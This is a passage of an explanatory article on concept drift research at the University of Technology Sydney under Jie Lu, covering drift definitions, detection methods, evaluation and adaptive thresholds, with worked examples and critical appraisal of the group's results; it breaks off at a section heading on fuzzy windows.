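# Concept drift research at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute under Jie Lu

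## What concept drift is, and the Sydney group that studies it

Concept drift is change over time in the data a machine-learning model handles. A model learns a rule from past examples, such as how to tell spam from ordinary email, and its users apply that rule assuming new cases will resemble the old ones. But spammers change their wording and customers change their habits, so a rule that was once accurate can become wrong even though nobody has altered it. Researchers on concept drift look for ways to detect these changes, describe them and repair the model. A group at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) under the computer scientist Jie Lu has worked on this for more than a decade.

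The group's survey of the field contains the definition that most of its work relies on. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, start from a data stream, meaning data that arrives in order over time. Each item in the stream is a pair: a list of measured features, X, and a label, y, which is the true answer. At time t the pairs follow a joint distribution $P_t(X,y)$, which gives the probability of every combination of features and label. Concept drift occurs at t if

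$$P_t(X,y) \neq P_{t+1}(X,y).$$

The joint distribution is the product of two parts, $P_t(X,y) = P_t(X) \times P_t(y|X)$, where $P_t(X)$ is the mix of inputs and $P_t(y|X)$ is the probability of each label given the input. Drift is virtual if only the mix of inputs changes. If $P_t(y|X)$ changes, so that the same input should now get a different label, the drift is real, which Lu and colleagues call "actual drift". In many applications both changes happen together.

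Their example of real drift uses points spread evenly over a square ten units on a side, which a line divides into two classes. The line is $x_1+x_2=8$ at time t and $x_1+x_2=9$ at t+1. The old line cuts off a corner triangle with an area of 32, and the new line cuts off one of 40.5. The square has an area of 100, so the strip between the lines holds 8.5% of the points, and only these change class. The inputs are still spread evenly, so monitoring them alone would not reveal the drift. A model that had learned the old line perfectly would now misclassify every point in the strip and no others, an error rate of 8.5%. Minku, another drift researcher, uses the share of the input space whose class has changed as one measure of a drift's severity, which here is also 8.5%.

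### Hard cases for the definition

Virtual drift leaves the true boundary between the classes where it was, so it doesn't harm a perfect model, but it can raise the error rate of an imperfect one. Suppose the true line has always been at 9 and the model has learned to put it at 8. If the points are spread evenly, the model is wrong 8.5% of the time. If the inputs then shift so that half of them fall between the two lines, the error rate rises to 50%, although no input has changed its label. Real drift can also make a model more accurate. A model that puts the line at 9 when the true line is at 8 becomes perfect if the true line moves to 9.

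So drift depends only on the data, while a loss of accuracy also depends on the model. Researchers do not always keep the two separate. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Concept Drift Adaptation for Learning with Streaming Data* (2018), group member Anjin Liu defines drift as a change in the distribution underlying the data, which matches the formula. In the introduction, he instead defines it as a continuing decrease in a model's accuracy.

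Whether a change is real or virtual also depends on what the model predicts. In a public lecture published by UTS, Lu says that people once used their phones for calls but now use them mostly for photos, messages and the internet, with calls down to perhaps 5% of use. If a phone company predicts phone use from a customer's age, usage is the label and the drift is real. If the company instead uses those habits as inputs to predict who will cancel a contract, the same change may be purely virtual.

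A more technical difficulty is that Lu and colleagues write the definition in two forms and treat them as one, though the two can disagree. Besides the step-by-step formula above, they give a pooled one, $F_{0,t}(X,y) \neq F_{t+1,\infty}(X,y)$, which compares all data up to t with all data after it. If the line jumps once, just after moment 100, and then stays put, the step-by-step formula holds only at t = 100. The pooled formula already holds at t = 50, because the later data include the new concept and the earlier data do not, and it still holds at t = 150. If the line instead alternates between 8 and 9 at every step, the step-by-step formula holds at every moment. But after any even number of steps, the pooled past and the pooled future are each half one concept and half the other, so the pooled formula does not hold.

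Nobody can compute either formula in practice. The pooled formula requires data from the infinite future. The step-by-step formula requires the whole distribution at a single moment, but Lu and colleagues point out that a single data item carries too little information to estimate it. Practical methods instead compare two finite stretches of data, and the length of those stretches determines what counts as drift. Electricity demand differs between noon and midnight, so comparing individual hours shows drift every day, while comparing whole weeks may show none.

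The choice of features matters as much. Suppose the correct label for the same reading is different in the morning and at night. If the features don't include the time of day, this looks like real drift. With the hour added to X, the rule from inputs to labels stays fixed and only the mix of inputs changes. Lu and colleagues allow for this when they write that drift may come from hidden variables that nobody can measure directly. So some real drift is better fixed by recording one more variable than by retraining.

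Not everyone uses the term this broadly. Lu and colleagues cite a scheme that Moreno-Torres and four co-authors proposed in 2012, which uses "dataset shift" as the general name. It covers covariate shift (roughly, a change in the inputs), prior probability shift (a change in how common each label is) and concept shift. Only concept shift corresponds to real drift. Lu and colleagues grant that this scheme separates the topics clearly, but they choose the wider sense because the changes usually occur together, a growing number of publications define drift by the joint distribution, and a change in either part of that distribution carries important information about the learning environment. These arguments are reasonable, but under the wider sense, a reader told only that "drift occurred" can't know whether any input now needs a different answer.

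### Patterns over time, and how to score a model

Drift is also usually divided into four types by how it unfolds, which the moving line can illustrate. In sudden drift, the line jumps from 8 to 9 at once. In incremental drift, it moves through 8.1, 8.2 and so on. In gradual drift, some items follow the old line and some the new, and more follow the new one over time until it replaces the old. In recurring drift, an old concept comes back, as when the line returns to 8 a year later. The label of a point at $x_1+x_2=8.5$ flips once under incremental drift, when the line passes it, but switches back and forth for a while under gradual drift before it settles.

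Liu argues that such lists, one of which had reached fourteen types, in most situations contribute nothing clear to detecting drift or adapting to it. He has a point about sudden, gradual and incremental drift, since Lu and colleagues give the same goal for all three, which is to keep the drop in accuracy small and recover fast. For recurring drift, however, an engineer benefits from keeping old models, and the task is to quickly find the past concept that best matches the present one.

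In ordinary machine learning, researchers set aside a test sample once and score the model on it. Lu and colleagues note that under drift, a held-out sample works only if it represents the concept in force at the time of the test. This restricts the method to synthetic data, where the experimenter knows when each drift happens. Most researchers on streams instead use test-then-train evaluation, also known as prequential evaluation. The model predicts the label of each new item, the experimenter records the error, and the model then learns from the item. The score is a running sum of losses, $S=\sum_{t} f(\hat{y}_t, y_t)$, where $f$ might be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. This method doesn't require knowing when the drift happened, and it uses every item for both testing and training.

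The way errors are averaged greatly affects the result. Suppose a model correctly places the line at 8 and never updates, and the true line moves to 9 after 1,000 points. The model makes about 85 errors in the next 1,000 points. Its error rate over the whole stream is then 4.25%, which looks tolerable, but its current error rate, measured over the latest 500 points, is about 8.5%. Experimenters can track the current rate with a sliding window like this one, or by giving older errors steadily less weight in the average.

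Test-then-train scores have other weaknesses. They depend on the order in which the data arrived, so some researchers repeat the test on reshuffled versions that keep neighbouring items close together. When labels come in long runs, a trivial rule that repeats the last label can also score very well. The Kappa-Temporal statistic corrects for this with $(p-p_{per})/(1-p_{per})$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy and $p_{per}$ is that of the trivial rule. A model with 90% accuracy scores only 0.33 on a stream where the trivial rule gets 85%. The test-then-train procedure also depends on the true label arriving soon after the prediction, which often doesn't happen outside the laboratory.

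### The group in Sydney

Lu came to UTS as a lecturer in December 2000. According to her Academia Europaea member entry, *Jie Lu*, she directed the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence from February 2017 to August 2020, and has since directed the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute (AAII), which continued the centre's work. She still led the institute in July 2026 (UTS, 2026). Drift is one of many subjects studied there. The institute has 35 academic staff and more than 200 doctoral students, according to UTS's *Meet the AAII team*.

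The drift research predates both the centre and the institute. Much of it comes from the Decision Systems and e-Service Intelligence Lab, where Liu wrote his thesis under Jie Lu and Guangquan Zhang, a co-author on most of the group's drift papers. Liu credits Ning Lu, an earlier member, with drawing him to the subject. Ning Lu was lead author of two papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, written with Zhang and Jie Lu. The 2014 paper presents a way to detect drift by comparing groups of similar cases in old and new data, and the 2016 paper presents a way to use that comparison to decide which stored cases a system should throw away.

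The Australian Research Council, a federal funding body, has supported the work through several grants. One, DP150101645, paid for the survey. Another, worth 467,000 Australian dollars, ran from June 2019 to September 2022 and funded research on drift across several data streams at once. Its stated purpose was to provide "application-ready" decision support for uses including cybersecurity and bushfire control (Australian Research Council, *Drift learning for decision-making in dynamic multi-stream environments*, 2018).

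The largest sum came with Lu's Australian Laureate Fellowship, FL190100149, which ran from 2020 to 2024. UTS said the Australian Research Council contributed 3.3 million dollars and the university 2.3 million. Only part of this went to drift research. UTS's *Autonomous Learning for Decision Making in Complex Situations* lists "autonomous drift learning" beside programs on transfer learning (reusing knowledge from one domain in another) and reinforcement learning (learning from the results of actions). Lu's next big award was less related to drift. The council's *2025 Industry Laureate Profile* describes a project on personalised machine learning for women's health.

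### The 2018 review

*Learning under Concept Drift*, which first appeared in 2018, is the group's attempt to organise the whole field. The group searched four publication databases by keyword and kept articles that presented a new theory, algorithm or method, or reported an application. They sorted these into detection, understanding and adaptation, then filtered each category for work that was mainly from the previous ten years, or that had appeared in strong venues or gathered many citations. They ended with 137 articles, along with 10 synthetic and 14 real-world datasets. They do not report the keywords or how many articles they removed at each step, so nobody could repeat the search exactly. Because they sorted the articles before the final filter, the three categories also affected which articles were selected.

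Two broad surveys preceded the Sydney review. João Gama, a co-author of the Sydney review, was lead author of the 2014 survey, which deliberately left some topics to other publications, including the details of changes in $P(X)$. The other survey, from 2015, contrasted active and passive ways of handling change. Lu and colleagues updated the coverage and added a family of detectors that combine several statistical tests. Their main addition was to make "understanding" a separate step between detection and adaptation. Detection establishes whether drift has happened. Understanding determines when it began, how long it lasted, how severe it is, and where in the input space it lies. Adaptation then uses this information. Adjusting the existing model may be enough for mild drift, while severe drift may call for a new model. If drift is confined to one region, the rest of the old model remains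 usable.

The example of the moving line supports this. An engineer who knew that only the strip between 8 and 9 had changed could keep everything the model had learned about the other 91.5% of the square. But according to the review, few drift detectors can locate a change. All the detectors it covers signal when drift occurs, usually late, because they need a minimum amount of new data first. Most of those that compare old and new data directly can also measure the drift's severity. The review describes four methods that can locate the change, two from the Sydney group and a third from Gama, so the category partly described its authors' own work. It may still be a good category, but the field had not yet organised itself around it.

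Other findings also fit the review's framework poorly. Lu and colleagues report that few adaptation methods used drift severity, even when a detector had measured it. They also found that research on retraining after an explicit alarm had slowed, while models that adjust themselves continuously and ensembles (sets of models that vote) had become more popular. These methods often don't need a separate detector. In her lecture, Lu compared retraining after an alarm to a cleaner who looks round the room and wipes only the dirty table, and continuous adjustment to one who comes at eight every morning and cleans everything. The review's framework is designed for the first approach. Lu and colleagues therefore asked future researchers to make detectors report the severity and location of drift as well as its timing, so that adaptation methods could use this information. They also asked for more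 work on drift without true labels and for an agreed way to choose real-world test data.

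## Detecting that data has changed, how much and where

Two samples from the same source always differ a little, so a drift detector has to distinguish real change from chance. Lu and colleagues split this job into four stages. First, the detector collects old and new data. Second, it optionally models the data, for example by keeping only the most sensitive features. Third, it computes a statistic for how far apart the old and new data are, which Lu and colleagues consider the hardest stage. Fourth, a significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a statistic at least that large. The group's own detectors differ mostly in the second and third stages.

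### The error rate as a baseline

The Drift Detection Method, which Gama and three co-authors published in 2004, is a useful baseline because it is simple and widely cited. It tracks the error rate over all predictions made since the model was last replaced. After $i$ predictions, the error rate $p_i$ has a standard deviation of $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. The method stores $p_{min}$ and $s_{min}$, the values of $p_i$ and $s_i$ when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when $p_i+s_i$ reaches $p_{min}+2s_{min}$ and an alarm when it reaches $p_{min}+3s_{min}$. It starts training a new model at the warning and replaces the old model with it at the alarm.

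Suppose a model has been wrong 10% of the time over 1,000 items. Then $s_{min}$ is about 0.0095, which puts the warning level at 0.119 and the alarm level at 0.128. If the error rate jumps to 20% and the errors arrive evenly, the warning comes after about 105 more items and the alarm after about 240. That leaves only about 135 items for training the new model. If the error rate had stayed at 10% for 10,000 items before the jump, the alarm would have taken about 640 items, because a longer history dilutes the new errors. ADWIN, an error-rate detector from 2007, reduces this problem by comparing the older and newer parts of its data at every possible split point.

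An error-rate detector can show when a model got worse, but not where, because it records only whether each prediction was right or wrong and averages over the whole input space. When the line in the earlier example moved from 8 to 9, all the new errors fell in one strip, but the same number of errors scattered over the square would have produced the same error rate. The rise in error rate also measures drift severity only indirectly, and if a change corrects as many errors as it creates, the error rate stays the same. One older method does locate drift by running a separate error test in each node of a decision tree, but it works only with tree models.

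### Competence models

In *Concept drift detection via competence models* (2014), Ning Lu, Zhang and Jie Lu instead compared the data directly. They designed their detector for case-based reasoning, in which a program stores solved cases and answers a new problem by retrieving similar ones. Ning Lu, Jie Lu and colleagues extended the detector in *A Concept Drift-Tolerant Case-base Editing Technique* (2016).

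For each stored case, the program lists the cases it can help to solve and the cases that can help to solve it. These form a neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods overlap, so a case that belongs to four of them contributes a quarter of its weight to each. The distance between the old and new samples is the sum of the differences in weight over all neighbourhoods where the old sample has more. If three neighbourhoods hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the old sample and 30%, 30% and 40% of the new one, the distance is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how severe the change is.

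The detector uses a permutation test to judge whether 0.2 is large. It pools the two samples, then repeatedly splits them at random and recomputes the distance. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance of 0.2 or more, the original distance is unlikely to be due to chance. The test requires no assumption about how the cases are distributed.

The neighbourhoods that contribute most to the distance mark the drift region. In a demonstration with two classes separated by a moving circle, these neighbourhoods roughly covered the area where labels had changed, but also included a small patch in one corner where none had. Ning Lu and colleagues attribute the patch to a local rise in negative cases, which an unrepresentative sample can cause.

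The 2014 paper describes eight sets of experiments in which the method detected drift and located it accurately. Liu later compared the method with other detectors on synthetic streams containing 99 changes each. On average, it detected 78 changes on time and 8 late, and missed 13, with about 6 false alarms. Liu's own detector, which compares density among nearest neighbours, missed about 6 changes, with a similar number of false alarms.

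On real data the advantage over simpler methods was less clear. Liu ran ten approaches on five datasets and ranked them by the accuracy of the resulting models. His detector came first, but the competence model came fifth, behind HDDM-W, an error-rate detector. With the same simple classifier, the competence model took an average of 137 seconds and HDDM-W took 1.4. The competence model also has to keep every case in memory, and the computation grows with the square of the number of cases. *An online competence-based concept drift detection algorithm* (2016) gives these as reasons why the original is unsuited to online use. *Fuzzy Competence Model Drift Detection for Data-driven Decision Support Systems*, by Dong, Zhang and colleagues, describes another variant, in which the neighbourhoods have fuzzy boundaries.

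### Telling outdated cases from noise

Knowing where drift happened helps a case-based reasoning system judge whether a new case that contradicts its neighbours is a mistake or the first example of a new concept. In the moving-line example, the first new point between 8 and 9 has a different label from all the old points around it. Ordinary noise removal would delete it, and might keep deleting such points, which would prevent the system from learning the new line.

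The 2016 method starts from an existing rule that deletes a case if it has contributed to wrong answers and the other stored cases can solve everything it covers. After the detector finds drift, the method applies this rule to new cases only outside the drift region. Inside the region, it keeps each new case and checks the older cases that conflict with it. The rule alone can't remove groups of outdated cases, because two wrong cases can support each other. The method therefore also records how well each case performed in its latest retrievals and applies a statistical test to that record.

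A second step removes redundant cases once the store exceeds its size limit. Many earlier methods keep only the cases near the boundary between classes. Ning Lu and colleagues thin the store evenly instead, partly because the drift detector compares distributions of cases and would give misleading results if the store had lost its typical ones. They report that on several public datasets their technique was significantly more accurate than other editing methods under drift, and still performed well when the data didn't change.

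### Local drift degree

In 2017 Liu and three colleagues published a simpler measure of where data has changed. It compares how densely the old and new data fill a small region $W$:

$$\delta_W=\frac{|B_W|/n_B}{|A_W|/n_A}-1.$$

Here $|A_W|$ and $|B_W|$ are the numbers of old and new items in the region, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the two samples. A local drift degree of 0 means no change. If the region holds 50 of 1,000 old items and 40 of 500 new ones, the local drift degree is $0.08/0.05-1=0.6$, so the region has become 60% denser.

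The method computes this for each item's neighbourhood, which by default is the nearest tenth of the pooled data. It then shuffles and re-splits the pooled data to estimate how much the values vary by chance. Items whose values fall in the lowest or highest 5% of that chance distribution count as drifted. The method would therefore flag about a tenth of the items even if nothing had changed, so a map of flagged items is not enough to prove that drift occurred.

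Liu uses the map to rebuild the training set without discarding old data from stable regions. His method pools the old training data with a recent batch and sorts the items into three groups by whether their region has become denser, become sparser or stayed the same. It then resamples so that the groups have the same proportions as in the recent batch.

In one test, Liu drew 1,000 old points from a round two-dimensional cloud and 500 new ones from a cloud with three times the variance. The flagged points formed the expected ring. He then compared the full method with six others on three real streams, running it 50 times on each because the resampling is random. It had the highest accuracy on electricity prices (87.8%, against 86.8% for the runner-up) and on spam (94.1% against 92.5%). On weather data it came fourth with 72.6%, behind a best score of 74.9%. These are good results, but three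 datasets give little evidence of which method would do best on other data.

### Equal-intensity k-means

A more traditional approach is to divide the input space into bins, count the old and new items in each, and apply Pearson's chi-square test. The test adds up $(O-E)^2/E$ over all the counts, where $O$ is the observed count and $E$ is the count expected if nothing had changed. Its alarm threshold comes from a standard formula, so the test needs no reshuffling. The hard part is choosing the bins. *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning* (Liu, Lu and Zhang, 2020) follows a textbook rule that each bin should hold at least 50 items, with an expected count of at least 5.

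Large bins satisfy this rule easily but can hide drift. If a bin has 60 items on its left side and 40 on its right, and the new data reverses those numbers, the total is still 100 and the test detects no change. Liu and colleagues therefore want as many compact bins as the 50-item minimum allows, and none that stretch across the gap between clusters.

Their algorithm begins with one bin for every 50 old items, so 2,000 items give 40 bins. It picks the most isolated item, groups it with its nearest neighbours to form the first bin, removes the group and repeats. The centres of these groups become the starting points for k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each item to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its items. If some bins are still too small, the algorithm stretches the distances to the centres of crowded bins, so that items at their edges move to emptier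 ones. If that fails, it starts again with one bin fewer.

Liu and colleagues tested this on six kinds of synthetic two-dimensional data, with 2,000 old items and 200 new ones. For each kind, they generated 250 new samples with drift and 250 without, and repeated the whole test 50 times. At a 5% significance level, the detector's false-alarm rate averaged 4.27%, but it missed 58.5% of the drifts on average. This was still the lowest average miss rate among the six methods they compared; the worst result was nearly 80%. The changes were small, and a 20% increase in variance, for instance, went undetected about 80% of the time. Using 5,000 old items instead of 2,000 reduced the average miss rate only to 56.3%.

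They also constructed eight tests from five real datasets by drawing old and new samples from different populations, such as different mixes of flying insects. The detector missed 32.6% of these changes on average, with a false-alarm rate of 4.48%. It missed no changes between two kinds of particle-physics event in one dataset, but 87% in one of the tests on Higgs boson data. Ordinary k-means bins missed slightly more on average, 33.7%, but caused about half as many false alarms. The careful binning helped most on the insect data, where it cut the miss rate from 33% to 12%.

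Neither this detector nor local drift degree would reveal the moving line if applied to the inputs alone. Liu and colleagues suggest addressing this in their detector by treating the label as an extra feature or testing each class separately. Both require true labels. Even then, an alarm doesn't show whether the drift is real or virtual.

### The prediction-uncertainty index

A more recent detector from the group goes back to the model's predictions but uses more information from each one. Pengqian Lu, Jie Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, replace the error with an index:

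$$u_i=1-f_{y_i}(x_i),$$

where $f_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the true class. If an email is spam and the model gave spam a probability of 0.95, the index is 0.05. At a probability of 0.55 the model is still right, but the index is 0.45. An error-rate detector would treat these two predictions as identical.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in each of two windows of 1,000 items, but fewer of its correct answers are confident in the second:

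| | Correct, confident | Correct, marginal | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First window | 750 | 150 | 100 |
| Second window | 650 | 250 | 100 |

The error rate is 10% in both, so an error-rate detector would raise no alarm. If the two windows had the same mix, the expected counts in each would be 700, 200 and 100. The chi-square statistic is

$$\chi^2=2\left(\frac{50^2}{700}+\frac{50^2}{200}+\frac{0^2}{100}\right)\approx 32.1.$$

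With 2 degrees of freedom, chance would produce a value this large only about once in 10 million times.

The full detector works on chunks of data, usually of 1,000 items. It keeps all the chunks since the last alarm and tries cutting them into an earlier and a later window at different points. For each cut, it sorts the correct answers into bins with equal-intensity k-means, starting from five bins, and puts all the errors in one extra bin. It then runs the chi-square test and raises an alarm if the p-value for any cut is below a threshold. It skips some cuts to save time, but the paper's text and pseudocode give opposite rules for which ones.

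#### What the guarantee covers

Pengqian Lu and colleagues prove that if two windows have identical histograms of the index, they also have identical error rates. This follows because the errors have their own bin, and the share of items in that bin is the error rate. The reverse doesn't hold, as the example above shows. Their proofs put the correct answers in one bin and divide up the errors, while the algorithm does the opposite, but the argument works either way.

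From this they conclude that the index is "theoretically proven always to outperform error rate-based drift measurements". That goes too far, because the proof concerns exact equality, while a detector has to decide whether a difference is statistically significant. Suppose the errors rise from 100 in one sample of 1,000 to 130 in the next, and the correct answers stay evenly divided among five bins. A chi-square test on right and wrong answers alone gives a statistic of 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.04. With the five bins kept separate and the errors as a sixth, the statistic is still 4.4, but it has 5 degrees of freedom and the p-value is about 0.49. The extra bins can therefore make a test miss a change that a test of the error rate alone would detect.

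How early the warning comes also depends on the kind of drift. The clearest early warnings are of virtual drift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels for them don't. If inputs move towards the model's boundary, correct answers become marginal, and the index changes, before any become wrong. But if the labels change while the inputs and the model stay the same, an answer goes from right to wrong without first becoming marginal.

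Some of those warnings may be unnecessary. Pengqian Lu and colleagues ask why anyone should look for drift that hasn't affected the error rate. They answer that the chi-square test separates meaningful shifts from minor variations, and that users can adjust the threshold to suit their tolerance for false alarms. This deals with random fluctuation, but not with real but harmless changes. With 100,000 items in each window, the p-value would be about 3 in a billion if just one answer in a hundred moved from confident to marginal. An engineer would still need to decide whether such a shift was worth retraining for.

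The threshold limits the false alarm rate for each pair of windows, not for the whole search. At a threshold of 0.001, a search over 20 cuts could produce a false alarm up to 2% of the time, and the search runs again with every new chunk. Pengqian Lu and colleagues acknowledge this but do not correct for it.

#### Results

The researchers compared the new detector with seven established ones on eight datasets and three types of model, repeating each experiment 100 times. When the models learned from every chunk, the new detector gave the highest accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations of dataset and model. When the models trained only at the start and after alarms, it did so in 15. The new detector had an advantage because it was tested at three thresholds and each rival at only one. But this made little difference, since the strictest threshold alone, 0.00001, would have given the highest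 accuracy in the same 17 combinations in the first setting and in 13 of the 15 in the second.

The detector won many comparisons narrowly and lost some by a wide margin. With a simple naive Bayes model that trained only after alarms, the detector's best accuracy on the electricity data was 62.8%, compared with 70.0% for an older detector, the Page-Hinkley test. The strictest threshold usually did best. Pengqian Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of high sensitivity, but it could also mean that the looser thresholds caused needless retraining.

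In a second comparison, against five recent methods, the detector came first on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was a dataset of flight delays, where it scored 64.6% and ADLTER, an earlier method from the same group, scored 70.0%. Pengqian Lu and colleagues suggest that ADLTER's tree ensembles are better suited to that dataset's 679 features. On one synthetic dataset, the detector scored 98.49%, only 0.83 points above the 97.66% that their table gives for the best rival, though they describe the lead as 2.8%. The detector also did best on a stream of images that they designed to imitate a user whose interests change.

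All of these results are accuracies. The paper doesn't report false alarms or detection delay, so it is stronger evidence that the detector helps models stay accurate than that it gives early warning. Like the error rate, the index needs the true label of every item. It also can't locate the drift region, because its bins divide predictions by confidence rather than by position in the input space.

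## Adapting the model, with fuzzy and multi-stream methods

The review by Lu and colleagues sorts the ways to adapt a model after detecting drift into three groups and matches each to a kind of drift. If the drift is global, so that the old rule is wrong almost everywhere, they suggest training a new model on the latest data. A shorter window of data reflects the current concept better but gives the new model less to learn from. For recurring drift, they suggest an ensemble, which keeps old models and gives one of them more weight when its concept returns. For regional drift, they suggest repairing part of the existing model. Many such methods use decision trees, because a tree can replace the branch that covers the drift region without changing the others.

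### When to adapt

Every detector needs a threshold, and the group has come to think that choosing it well may matter more than inventing a better statistic. In *Concept Drift Detection Delay Index*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022) adjusted the thresholds of several leading detectors until all had the same sensitivity. The detectors then gave similar results. So when a new detector beats older ones, the reason may be that they were run at different sensitivities. Liu and colleagues also found that higher sensitivity improved accuracy on streams that changed often, and they concluded that a threshold should change with the stream.

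Detectors still aren't interchangeable. For *What Changed?* (2026), researchers tuned several detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanging streams, then tested them on SEA, a synthetic stream with a moving line like the one in the earlier example. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes and the Page-Hinkley test missed all of them. The Drift Detection Method raised false alarms at every setting they tried. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) also reports significant differences between detectors on every measure it covers, including false alarms and delay. These results concern detection, though. A model that learns from every new item can recover from many drifts without any alarm, so detectors that differ a lot in what they catch can still lead to similar accuracy.

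Pengqian Lu, Jie Lu and colleagues take up the idea of a moving threshold in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025). They first prove that perfect detection, with no false alarms and no delay, can lower accuracy. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time meets a single item from a new concept before the old concept returns. A perfect detector raises two alarms, and the system discards its model each time. If relearning the old concept takes 200 items at an average accuracy of 70%, the alarms cause about 40 extra errors, whereas ignoring the stray item would have caused at most one.

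A small permanent change can have the same effect. If the line moves from 8 to 8.1, only 0.8% of the points change class, and a new model trained on a few dozen items would probably misplace the line by more than 0.1. The argument depends on adaptation doing substantial harm, because a system that could restore its old model would lose very little.

The same stray item helps to prove their second theorem, that no single threshold is best for every stream. A threshold low enough to catch a permanent switch at once will also react to the stray. Their third theorem compares thresholds that vary over time with constant ones:

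$$\max_{\{\theta_t\}} A(\{\theta_t\};D)\;\geq\;\max_{\theta} A(\theta;D),$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on stream $D$, $\theta$ is a constant threshold and $\{\theta_t\}$ is a sequence of thresholds. This is true almost by definition, because a constant threshold is one of the possible sequences. It says "at least as good", while Pengqian Lu and colleagues describe the dynamic strategy as "strictly superior to any static one".

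To argue for the stronger version, they cut the stream into segments with one drift each and pick the best threshold for each segment. They reason that if those thresholds differ, no constant can match them all. But accuracy changes only when an alarm does, so a segment usually has a range of equally good thresholds, and one constant may lie in all the ranges. The proof also assumes that the segments are independent, although each inherits its model from the one before. Most importantly, they pick the thresholds in hindsight and don't show that an algorithm could find them while the data is still arriving.

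#### Three models after an alarm

The algorithm they propose, Dynamic Threshold Determination, uses each alarm as an experiment. It runs three models side by side for a few chunks of data (they suggest three) and lets the most accurate one take over. The winner also determines the next threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the detector's statistic has just risen from 0.06 to 0.12:

| Model | What it does at the alarm | Threshold if it wins |
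|---|---|---|
| Early | Adapts as if the alarm had come one chunk sooner, using the previous chunk | 0.06 |
| Reactive | Adapts now, using the current chunk | 0.10 |
| Previous | Does not adapt | Just above 0.12 |

If the early model performs best, the alarm probably came too late, so the detector becomes more sensitive. If the previous model performs best, the alarm was probably false or not worth acting on, so the detector becomes less sensitive. While the comparison runs, the system predicts with whichever model did best on the last chunk. Running three models can triple the computation during this period.

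The main example is Airline, the flight-delay dataset from the group's earlier tests, with 58,000 flights in 58 chunks. The older detector HDDM-W raised 36 alarms, so the system rebuilt its naive Bayes model in more than half of the chunks. Its accuracy was 48.64%, worse than random guessing. With the dynamic threshold, HDDM-W raised 3 alarms and accuracy rose to 58.31%. On Sine, a synthetic stream, the threshold raised the accuracy of a neural network paired with the detector KSWIN from 77.74% to 94.14% and reduced the standard deviation across runs from about 10 points to 0.8.

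Most gains were much smaller. With naive Bayes and four older detectors (KSWIN, the Drift Detection Method, Page-Hinkley and HDDM-A), the algorithm raised accuracy in 60 of 64 comparisons, often by less than a percentage point. The largest of the four losses was on Airline, where accuracy with HDDM-A fell from 55.62% to 52.17% when the model trained only after alarms.

The Airline dataset was also difficult for the group's own detector based on the prediction-uncertainty index. With a single neural network, the dynamic threshold lowered the detector's accuracy at all three starting thresholds under both training schemes. Pengqian Lu and colleagues attribute such losses to a candidate model doing well by chance during the short comparison. Losses in all six cases look more systematic than that, although each was under one percentage point. With ensembles of five networks, the dynamic threshold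 raised accuracy to about 65.6%, still well below the 70.0% that the group's older ADLTER reached.

The experiments also don't show how much adjusting the threshold helps. Choosing the best of three models after each alarm should help even if the threshold never moves, because it undoes many harmful retrainings. Pengqian Lu and colleagues found that varying the length of the comparison made little difference, but they did not test the three-way comparison with a fixed threshold.

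### Fuzzy time windows

Even a well-timed alarm doesn't identify which data belongs to the new concept. The Drift Detection Method trains the new model only on items that arrived since its warning. That suits sudden drift, but gradual drift has no single moment when the old concept ends.

Fuzzy set theory offers a way to avoid a sharp cut between the old concept and the new one. In a fuzzy set, an item has a degree of membership between 0 and 1 instead of being simply in or out. An item that arrives halfway through a change can then belong to both concepts with a membership of 0.5 in each. This description fits incremental drift most literally. In gradual drift, each item still follows one concept or the other, so a membership of 0.5 mostly reflects uncertainty about which one it follows.

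Liu, Zhang and Lu (2017), in *Fuzzy Time Windowing for Gradual Concept Drift Adaptation*, assign membership by order of arrival. In a window of $n$ items, item $i$ belongs to the new concept with the degree

$$\mu(i)=\begin{cases} i/(0.8n) & \text{if } i\leq 0.8n,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In a window of ten, the first item has a weight of 0.125, the fourth 0.5, and the last three 1. Suppose the model is wrong on items 2, 7, 9 and 10. The unweighted error rate is 40%. The wrong items have a combined weight of $0.25+0.875+1+1=3.125$, out of a total of 6.5, so the error rate for the new concept is $3.125/6.5$, or about 48%. The paper gives no separate formula for the old concept, but if each item's membership in it is one minus its weight for the new concept, the old error rate is $0.875/3.5$, or 25%.

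The detector tests whether the two weighted rates differ significantly. After an alarm, the system trains a new model on the items received since the warning, again weighted by membership, so the newest count most. Liu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic curve, which rises faster at first and gives the fourth item a membership of 0.62. They define a third fuzzy set for noise, items that fit neither concept, but leave it out of the detector.

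They added the fuzzy window to two detectors, the Drift Detection Method (DDM) and ECDD, which already gives recent errors more weight. These are the accuracies with the first membership formula, in per cent. HDDM-W, which also favours recent errors, is included for comparison:

| Dataset | DDM | Fuzzy DDM | ECDD | Fuzzy ECDD | HDDM-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 86.15 | 86.85 | 84.86 | 84.77 | 84.84 |
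| Electricity | 81.18 | 85.93 | 86.76 | 86.91 | 84.09 |
| Airline (full) | 65.33 | 67.25 | 63.64 | 63.69 | 65.34 |
| Spam | 89.54 | 89.65 | 88.84 | 91.27 | 91.65 |

Liu and colleagues write that the fuzzy window improved both detectors on SEA, but ECDD got slightly worse. DDM mostly became more consistent, with the standard deviation of its accuracy over 50 generated streams falling from 6.0 points to 1.2. SEA is an odd test of a method for gradual drift, because its line jumps from 8 to 9, then to 7 and then to 9.5. On Spam, which researchers regard as a typical case of gradual drift, ECDD gained 2.4 points and DDM only 0.1.

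#### Does the fuzzy part matter?

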